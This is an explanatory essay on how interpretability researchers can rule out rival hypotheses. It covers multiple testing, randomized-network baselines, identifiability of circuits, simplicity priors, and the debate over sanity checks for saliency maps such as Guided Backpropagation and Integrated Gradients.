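Luck becomes a serious rival hypothesis when researchers search through many possibilities. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using analysis methods that were standard at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, takes its name from this experiment. A researcher who checks 10,000 neurons in a language model for a link with tense, at the usual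 threshold of 0.05, should expect about 500 to pass even if none is related to it. Testing those 500 again on new sentences would rule out most of them.

The score may also come from the input alone. Words such as "walked" and "yesterday" indicate the tense, so a classifier given only the words of each sentence might also get 92% right. The 184 correct answers that were decisive against guessing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1 against this rival. To exclude it, the probe has to do clearly better on the activations than a similar classifier does on the raw input. For a saliency map, the equivalent comparison is with a program that marks the outlines in an image without using a network.

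Another rival hypothesis is that the result reflects only the network's architecture and nothing it learned. Even an untrained network transforms its input, which can make some properties easier for a probe to read. Researchers can test this hypothesis by applying the same method to a randomized network, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Probes, sparse autoencoders and some saliency methods have all produced convincing results on randomized networks. Researchers can also keep the learned word vectors and randomize only the later layers. If the original network then scores better, this suggests that training the later layers made a difference.

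A trained network may also contain information it never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property.

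A probe tests only whether the activations contain the information. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher could copy the past-tense information into the activations for a present-tense sentence and see whether the model continues in the past tense. Such a switch would be better evidence than a drop in performance, because almost any damage to the activations can make a model worse, but random damage is unlikely to make it switch neatly to the past tense.

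Even if the model does switch, the activations might record the tense of the whole sentence or only the tense of the most recent verb. These match in most short sentences, so most tests would give the same result under both hypotheses. A sentence that begins "Yesterday the man who lives next door" distinguishes the two hypotheses, because it is about the past but its most recent verb is in the present. A different mechanism that produces the same behaviour is the hardest rival to exclude, because it predicts nearly everything the favoured hypothesis does and nobody has a complete list of such mechanisms.

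This order is only a rough guide, and excluding a strong rival does not always exclude the weaker ones. Interventions change the output of a randomized network too, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which causal methods found explanations in random networks. A researcher who has intervened successfully on a trained network still needs to compare it with a randomized one.

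### Identifiability and the two pathways

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if its different possible values would produce different distributions of data. In symbols,

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

If two values break this condition, every possible dataset is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1 and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

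*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this definition to explanations of networks. The researcher has to specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. Each explanation e then has an average error,

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

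where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest average error, apart from differences agreed not to matter. Whether a task is identifiable therefore depends on the questions as well as on the network.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component could produce it alone. The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit.

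Researchers often test a circuit by removing everything outside it, here by fixing those components at 0, and checking whether the output stays the same. With B removed, the output equals A, which equals X, so {A} passes. {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because nothing is removed. Only the empty circuit fails, since its output is always 0. The three remaining circuits all gave the observed outputs a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

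Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Preferring the smallest circuit also rules out the correct answer, {A, B}.

When we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. If {B} were the whole circuit, A would make no difference and the output would be 0, so this result refutes {B}. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 refutes {A} in the same way. For each experiment, the table gives the network's output and each circuit's prediction.

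| Experiment | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The run in which A is forced to 0 while X is 1 helped {B} pass its ablation test. The same run refutes {A}, because the output would have dropped to 0 if {A} were the circuit. The ablation test missed this because it removed only the components outside the circuit being tested.

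If at least one allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. A researcher who has run only the ablation tests should report that either pathway is enough to produce the output, rather than pick one.

The interventions in the table are interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records a component's value, then runs the network on a base input with that component set to the recorded value. For example, forcing A to 1 while X is 0 is an interchange with source X = 1 and base X = 0. The researcher makes the same swap in the proposed explanation and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match. When the swapped component is A, there are four pairs. The explanation {A, B} matches the network on all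 four, while {A} and {B} each match it on three and fail on different pairs.

The behaviour of the two-pathway network is overdetermined, which means that more than one mechanism is enough to produce it. Overdetermination also occurs in large networks, where researchers have removed components that seemed important and found that the behaviour did not change, because other components compensated. They call this the hydra effect.

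Underspecification is a different problem, in which the observations fit many hypotheses whether or not the network has redundant parts. This can happen, for example, when every doctor in the training sentences is a man. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with probes, attribution methods and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination with ablation and the search for circuits. For underspecification, the paper mainly recommends allowing fewer explanations, for instance by permitting only simple probes. It recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination. The sentence about a male nurse suggests that better-chosen inputs can also help with underspecification, without anyone having to decide in advance which explanations to exclude.

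### Counting the explanations of a small network

In the two-pathway network, it was easy to see which interventions to try. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements with perfect interchange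 intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

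Some of these explanations disagree more than others. In one XOR network, a neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. To interpret the neuron as a logic gate, the researcher has to choose a cut-off between "on" and "off". A low cut-off makes it a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1, while a high one makes it a NOR gate, which is on only when both are 0. Each gate fits into a complete account of how the network computes XOR. But this disagreement arises partly because the search allowed only two values per neuron. With three, the researcher could give each activation level its own value and wouldn't have to choose between the gates.

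Two other accounts of the same network agree about every neuron except the last. One interprets it as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P", where P and Q are the gates that feed it. The two accounts differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces because Q is 1 whenever P is 0. Many people would regard these as the same explanation. An intervention that forced both P and Q to 0 might still distinguish them, for the same reason that forcing A to 1 distinguished {A} from {B}.

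The totals therefore include some differences that may not matter. They are also lower bounds in most of the experiments, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits containing more than about 70% of the network.

The implications of these results for large language models are less clear. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. This seems fair, since a larger network has more places where an explanation could fit, and the hydra effect suggests that redundancy does not go away with size.

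### Can simplicity break the tie?

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they choose the simplest, or the one that explains more with less. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability researchers have good reason to prefer explanations with simplicity and other explanatory virtues, because these virtues are signs of truth. One of their motivating examples is a pair of papers that gave inconsistent mechanisms for the same model.

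Their own formulas help to show what this preference amounts to. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the score

log Pr(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complex the explanation is. The difference in score between two explanations is then

[log Pr(data | E1) − log Pr(data | E2)] + [k(E2) − k(E1)]

The first bracket is the weight of evidence. The second does not depend on the data and is added to the weight of evidence just as the prior log odds are. If complexity is measured in bits, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. An explanation that takes 40 bits to describe starts with odds of 4 to 1 over one that takes 42 bits, and an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the longer one would change the odds to 4 to 1 in its favour. When two explanations fit the data equally well, the first bracket is zero and the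 choice depends entirely on the prior.

Using a prior is fine. A penalty for complexity can guard against hypotheses invented to fit the data, much as spreading the prior over all 52 trick decks did in the card example.

A researcher who relies on a prior should say so and defend it. Simplicity is hard to defend as a general prior because it can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss counting the entities in an explanation, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and the two authors acknowledge that nobody has settled which is right for interpretability. They report that the choice matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, where switching from the number of active features to description length helped researchers choose how many features to learn and avoided some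 unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

Someone who prefers simple explanations because they think these are more likely to be true needs a reason to think that training produces simple mechanisms. The hydra effect is a reason to doubt this if "simple" means having the fewest components. In the two-pathway network, someone who preferred the fewest components would discard the correct circuit and keep the two incorrect ones. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. One way to defend a prior that favors simplicity would be to train many similar networks whose mechanisms can be established by other means, and count how often the simpler candidate is right.

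People also want explanations to be simple for reasons unrelated to truth. A printout of every calculation a network performs on an input is perfectly accurate, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is not a good explanation, because it is as complicated as the network. Readability is a good reason to choose a short explanation over a long one when the two are compatible, but it doesn't make the short one more probable when they contradict each other.

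Some of the virtues on their list are forms of evidence. For example, they define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation assigns to observations that were unavailable when it was devised. Comparing two explanations on fruitfulness therefore means calculating a likelihood ratio on new data, which a researcher with tied hypotheses should already be trying to do.

### Does there have to be one right explanation?

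Researchers usually write as if each behaviour had only one circuit that explains it. Méloux and colleagues list several papers that describe discovering or uncovering "the circuit" for a behaviour. Whether it matters that other circuits fit just as well depends on what people want from an explanation.

Realists want to know what the network is doing internally. In *A Mathematical Philosophy*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if a network performs well on new data, it has internal structure that explains its behaviour, and that there is one ideal explanation in terms of that structure. They call an explanation "behaviourally faithful" if it only reproduces the network's outputs, and "explanatorily faithful" if it also matches the intermediate steps that produce them.

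They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were not at least roughly true. Likewise, if an explanation accurately predicts a network's activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should under interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

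On this likelihood argument, such success is probable if the explanation is roughly right and very improbable if it is not. The argument works well for ruling out luck but less well for ruling out a different mechanism, because the XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations that all succeeded. Many of them contradict each other, so most are wrong, which means success was not improbable for a wrong explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they ask for more than the right outputs, and in the two-pathway network their conditions on interventions would reject {A} and {B}. The strength of the no-miracles argument therefore depends on how many rival explanations the tests would have rejected. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support it.

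Pragmatists care about what an explanation lets people do. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and scientists use both without difficulty. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the two-pathway network's output from X could use either {A} or {B}.

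But someone who believes {A} and tries to stop the network from outputting 1 by disabling A will fail, because B is still there. The two explanations are therefore equally useful for predicting the network's output, but both are misleading for controlling it. A pragmatist still has to say what the explanation is for and test it against rivals that matter for that use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which favours pragmatism, adds that usefulness also needs a baseline, since a method can score well on a practical task and still do no better than it would on a randomized network.

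The realist has to meet the stricter standard, because only evidence that singles out one explanation can show what the network is really doing. The pragmatist can stop once the remaining explanations agree about everything that matters for the purpose at hand. This may help less in safety work, because people often want to control a network or predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and explanations that fit the evidence equally well are most likely to make different predictions in those cases.

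### Keeping several hypotheses in play

The advice to work with several hypotheses is much older than neural networks. The geologist T. C. Chamberlin gave it in an 1889 lecture, which *Science* published the following year as *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. He warned that scientists become attached to their own theories as parents do to their children. They notice the facts that fit and overlook the ones that don't, even when they believe they hold the theory only provisionally. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation from the start, so that the investigator has less reason to favour one.

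Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this into a procedure. Scientists should devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt traced the idea of crucial experiments to Francis Bacon, who wanted to know whether bodies have weight by their own nature or because the earth attracts them. Bacon proposed taking a clock driven by weights and a clock driven by a spring to the top of a tall steeple. If the earth's attraction causes weight and fades with distance, the weight-driven clock should run slower there than on the ground. Weighing objects at ground level could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict that the objects will be heavy.

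Platt also claimed that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so quickly because scientists in those fields used this method systematically. *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) objects that he never showed that the more successful sciences had used it more often. The logic of choosing experiments that separate hypotheses does not depend on this historical claim.

A more serious problem for Platt's procedure is that the hypotheses on the list may all be wrong, or all partly right. Chamberlin had seen this. Geologists in his day disagreed about whether rivers, glaciers or movements of the earth's crust had formed the basins of the Great Lakes, and he thought all three had contributed. A geologist looking for a single cause would have stopped too early. The same can happen in the two-pathway network. A researcher who considers only {A} and {B} could force A to 1 while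 X is 0, see the network output 1, correctly exclude {B}, and conclude that the circuit is {A}.

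## Saliency maps that barely change when the model changes

A saliency map might depend only on the photograph and the network's architecture, not on anything the network has learned. In 2018, researchers at Google Brain tested this rival hypothesis by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. For some popular methods, the new maps looked almost the same as the old ones. Other researchers have disputed how much this shows, and the disagreement is largely about how each method computes its scores.

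### How the methods compute their maps

All the methods in this section start from the gradient. If S is the score of a chosen class, the simplest map gives pixel i the value

∂S/∂x_i

In a linear model, where S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the gradient of S with respect to x_i is the weight w_i, whatever the image. In deep networks, gradient maps tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps.

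Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

In the linear model, gradient times input gives pixel i an attribution of w_i x_i, the amount that the pixel adds to the class score. A black pixel has the value 0, so its attribution is always 0.

Integrated Gradients compares the image x with a baseline image b, which is usually black. It averages the gradient along the straight path from b to x, then multiplies by the change in the pixel:

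(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(b), so they divide the change in the class score among the pixels. With a black baseline, this method gives every black pixel a score of 0.

Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient itself. Most image classifiers contain many ReLU units, which output their input t if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To compute an ordinary gradient, the computer works backwards from the class score, and each ReLU passes on the gradient R that reaches it if t was positive. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that R must be positive too:

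gradient passed on = R if t > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

If a unit's input is 2 and the gradient reaching it is −3, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3 and Guided Backpropagation passes on 0. Guided Backpropagation's maps are much sharper than plain gradients, but they are not gradients of the class score.

Grad-CAM (also written GradCAM) stops at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter k produces a grid of activations A^k. Grad-CAM computes

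max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k), where α_k is the average of ∂S/∂A^k over the grid

and stretches the result over the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

### The resemblance to edge detectors

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, with no network and no training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, compared an edge detector's output with several saliency maps of the same photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps of the resulting image looked much like those of the original.

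A very small network helps to explain the resemblance. It slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

Σ_{k,l} a_{kl} w_{kl}

where the w_{kl} are the nine filter weights, and a_{kl} is 1 if the ReLU at the corresponding neighbouring position is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of even brightness, the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. The pattern of on and off changes only where the brightness changes. Even the plain gradient therefore draws edges in this network, and it does so with a random filter.

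This does not prove the map is wrong. In the NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one reviewer pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network really is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map of edges may describe it correctly. That is a fair point about this network, but there is a problem when a method draws the same edges for networks that compute different things.

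### Replacing the weights from the top down

The main experiment used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose top five guesses included the right answer 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues randomized its weights in 17 phases, starting with the layer that outputs the class scores and working back towards the input, and drew new maps as they went. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, their convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and a network without convolutions was 98.7%.

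They compared the maps by eye and with several measures. One was Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and measures how well the rankings agree. They computed it once with the signs kept and once with absolute values, so that −5 and 5 counted as the same score. On the ImageNet maps they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure of whether the edges in two maps run in the same directions.

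To find out how similar unrelated maps would score, they compared gradient-based maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and random noise with more random noise. The average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero except one, which was 0.078, for the edge directions in two pictures of noise. A value well above these means that two maps have something in common, though not necessarily anything about the network.

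Randomizing the model's weights greatly changed Gradient and Grad-CAM maps but hardly changed Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps. Other methods fell in between. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the published SmoothGrad map of a bird changed a lot but ended up as a noisy drawing of edges rather than pure noise. With gradient times input, the bird's outline stayed visible throughout. Integrated Gradients also kept the object's visible shape, but randomization scrambled the signs of its scores.

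Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones and replaced all its weights with random ones. The random network's Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the trained network's. A radiologist who approved of the trained network's map would have had to approve of the other map too, even though the random network had learned nothing about bones.

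The result for Guided Grad-CAM is less certain. The method multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which did change, by the Guided Backpropagation map. A NIPS reviewer complained that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero and the product should have been zero too.

### Training on shuffled labels

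In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images by memorizing them, but could only guess on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned about digits, it should look different for a network that has learned nothing general about them.

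In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated this test on handwritten digits with two versions of Integrated Gradients. For a model trained on shuffled labels, the standard version's maps still showed the digit. Maps from a version without the factor (x_i − b_i) looked random, so the visible digit had come from the image through that factor.

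The shuffled-label test has the advantage of comparing two trained networks, but its results are harder to interpret. Another NIPS reviewer noted that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. In that case, an accurate method could give similar maps for both networks.

### What an unchanging map is worth as evidence

Suppose a method's map depends on the image and the architecture but not on the weights. For any two hypotheses H1 and H2 about the weights, the map that the engineer sees was certain to appear:

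Pr(map | H1) / Pr(map | H2) = 1 / 1 = 1

"The network uses the lungs" and "the network uses the tag" are both hypotheses about the weights, since the architecture is the same either way. A map from such a method can't help the engineer choose between them, though it could still be evidence about the architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge.

A map of pure noise is just as useless, even though it changes every time, because a map is informative only if its changes depend on which hypothesis is true. Any particular pattern of noise is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is again 1.

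Most real methods are between these extremes, and for them the ratio depends on what the viewer takes from the map. An Integrated Gradients map traces the digit whether the network is trained or random, so the tracing is no evidence that the network has learned anything. A viewer might also read the same scores as showing that one stroke counts towards an 8 and another counts against it. That reading depends on the weights, so it could be evidence.

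Even if the trained and the random network give the same map, it also doesn't follow that every network does. The experiment compared one trained network with random versions of itself. Two trained networks might still give different maps, which is central to one of the objections below.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out mathematically why Guided Backpropagation changes so little. They began with a small convolutional network whose weights are all random. Each filter w is applied to small patches of the image, and the results pass through a ReLU. A last layer then multiplies each output by a weight V and adds up the products to get the class score.

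A filter w affects the gradient at a patch y only if its ReLU is on, which means that w·y > 0 and the filter points in roughly the same direction as the patch. The patch's contribution to the plain gradient map is the sum of these filters, each multiplied by its V. V is negative as often as it is positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave random noise.

Guided Backpropagation discards the terms with negative V, so nothing cancels. The map is then close to an average of all the random filters that point roughly the same way as the patch. If the weights have standard deviation c, that average is

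c√(2/π) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Filters that lean to one side of y are as common as filters that lean to the other, so the sideways parts average out and only the direction of the patch remains. Each patch therefore contributes a rescaled copy of itself, and together the patches redraw the photograph. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the whole map is approximately the input image. This holds for every class, so the map is insensitive to the class as well as to the weights.

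Not many filters are needed, because the patches are small. For patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The theory also correctly predicts that the effect depends on the patches being small. In a network where every hidden neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 neurons gave a worse copy than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

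With a trained network, Guided Backpropagation reproduces only part of the image. The network's first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more of the background. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, randomizing the final layers hardly affected the map, while randomizing the first convolutional layer made it blurry. With every layer random, the map reproduced the photograph in fine detail. Training therefore does affect the map, mostly by determining what it leaves out. People like these maps because they show a clean object on an empty background, but that can happen just because the object has more edges than the background.

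*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still describes this problem as a key challenge for methods that modify the gradient, whose maps are easy to interpret but barely change when the model's weights are randomized. The paper offers a single theory for several behaviours that earlier work had explained separately.

### Does the problem lie in how people draw the maps?

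The tests began with a shorter workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who co-invented Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* that their method's apparent insensitivity came from two choices in the analysis.

One choice that raised the rank correlation between maps was to include the black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients gives those pixels a score of exactly 0 whatever the network does. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if their other scores are unrelated. For two vectors of random positive numbers, sharing zeros in half the positions is enough to raise the correlation above 0.8.

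The other choice was to take absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlation between the maps of a trained digit network and its randomized versions, averaged over 50 images:

| Pixels compared | Signs of the scores | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| All | Ignored | Nearly 1.0 |
| Only those that are not black | Ignored | About 0.4 |
| All | Kept | 0.0 |

The pixel values could also explain the correlation of 0.4. Once the weights are random, each score is effectively the pixel's value multiplied by a random number. Two such maps still share the pixel values, and in a simulation this alone gave a correlation of 0.424.

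Adebayo and colleagues then reported the correlation both with and without signs in their full paper. The two groups now largely agree that Integrated Gradients keeps the shape and scrambles the signs, but they disagree about whether to blame the method or the display. For someone using the raw numbers, Sundararajan and Taly have the stronger argument. But most people look at the picture instead, as Sundararajan and Taly concede, and a picture that shows only the size of the scores will show the digit regardless of what the network learned. They also concede that the field needs better ways of drawing these maps. Keeping the signs would help, but the scrambled signs show only that the scores distinguish a trained network from a random one.

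When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized an Inception network, the structural similarity between old and new maps was almost twice as high for standard Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the input, as for the version without that multiplication. They recommend looking at both versions to see how much of a map comes from the image.

They also found that the results for images do not carry over to text. They tested BERT, a language model, after training it further to judge whether film reviews were positive. For both versions of Integrated Gradients, the maps made after randomization typically had close to zero similarity to the originals. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method scores each number, then adds the scores to get one per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so the structure of the input, which stays visible in maps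 of images, disappears. Whether Integrated Gradients "fails" the randomization test depends partly on the kind of data and on how the scores are combined.

### Does the problem lie in the choice of images?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an accurate saliency map for a trained network should mark the digit. An accurate map for a random network might mark it too, because the image contains no other information for the network to pass on. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps for the two networks are not evidence against the saliency method. They suspect the same is true for ImageNet, where photographs often show one object in the centre.

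They describe this as confounding, because the task affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. To avoid this, they built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should have different maps. In one task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digit images. They trained one network to say which shape had been added, if any, and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

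They also made pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso mattered for the label. A network trained on such pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps marked only the espresso. The maps marked both pictures for a random network and for an ordinary ImageNet network that had not yet learned the new task.

These experiments are closer to the engineer's problem than the original ones because they compare trained networks that rely on different parts of the same image. They refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the weights. They also fit the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the trained layers determine which patches survive, since a network that doesn't rely on the baboon may filter it out early.

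Yona and Greenfeld show example images but do not count how often the maps were right, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from their results. The tasks were also simple and artificial. We still don't know whether Guided Backpropagation would distinguish a network that uses the lungs from one that uses a hospital tag, because the maps for both networks might keep the edges of both the lungs and the tag. The original conclusion still applies, though, to an ordinary photograph of a single object. If a random network would also have produced an outline of the bird, the outline is no evidence that the trained network has learned to recognize birds.

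### How much should a map change?

Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule methods out, but researchers soon began using the similarity scores to rank methods, treating a larger change as better. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake.

Part of their argument is that noise gets the best scores. The formula for structural similarity includes the factor

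(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe some of its success to being noisy.

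They also argue that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of it intact, and that a faithful map should reflect this. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it, so the map should leave the lake unmarked. Strong activations also tend to remain important. When a random layer combines two activations, one five times as large as the other, and the larger one makes a positive contribution, the smaller one contributes more only about 6% of the time. Some architectures also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer near the top of one such network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so it was correct that the map barely changed.

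This weakens the results from partial randomization, but it does less to defend a method whose maps barely change when *every* layer is randomized, as with the bone X-rays.

Binder and colleagues also present evidence for Guided Backpropagation. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurred the 30 patches that each method scored highest, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation was more reliable than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients at finding patches that mattered to the network. But blurring the most detailed parts of a photograph would probably confuse most classifiers, and an edge detector might also find those parts. The result would be better evidence if the comparison had included an edge detector. Binder and colleagues warn that blurring is an imperfect test because it produces unnatural images.

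They conclude that the randomization test should be used only as a pass-or-fail check of whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. Gradient-based methods then did noticeably worse, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap between methods in structural similarity shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

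Their "efficient" version randomizes the whole network and does not compare the two maps directly. It calculates how disordered each map is, using the entropy ξ of its scores, and reports the relative increase:

[ξ(map after) − ξ(map before)] / ξ(map before)

A random network's explanation should be less orderly, so a larger increase in disorder counts as better. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings scores assigned at random ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

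Hedström and colleagues then checked whether the tests' scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the two revisions usually scored slightly better, between 0.53 and 0.74. A ranking that depends this heavily on the choice of measure is weak evidence about which method is more faithful.

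Every method they tried changed at least somewhat when they randomized the network, so every method, including Guided Backpropagation, passed the yes-or-no test. The earlier failures were therefore judgements that the maps had changed too little. A threshold on a similarity score can't determine how much change is enough, because a small change might be the one the user needs to see, and a large one might be noise. To find out, a researcher would have to pick a specific reading of the map, such as "it marks the lungs", and count how often that reading occurs for networks that work that way and for networks that don't.

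### What passing the test rules out

If a method passes the test, its maps depend somehow on the weights. A method needs this dependence to distinguish two networks with the same architecture. The test takes little compute, and it has exposed a real weakness in maps that many people found convincing. But it excludes only one rival hypothesis, that the map would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing. People look at a map of an accurate classifier to find out what it has learned, and few of them believe that its weights are random.

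A method that marked the lungs for every trained chest X-ray network and produced noise for every random one would pass the randomization test perfectly. A map of the lungs would then be overwhelming evidence that the network was trained, but it wouldn't help determine whether the network uses the lungs or the tag, because the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses would be 1. A NIPS reviewer had already remarked that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones. Yona and Greenfeld similarly suspect that passing the test is too weak a condition to separate existing methods, since both methods they tested met it once the tasks were suitable.

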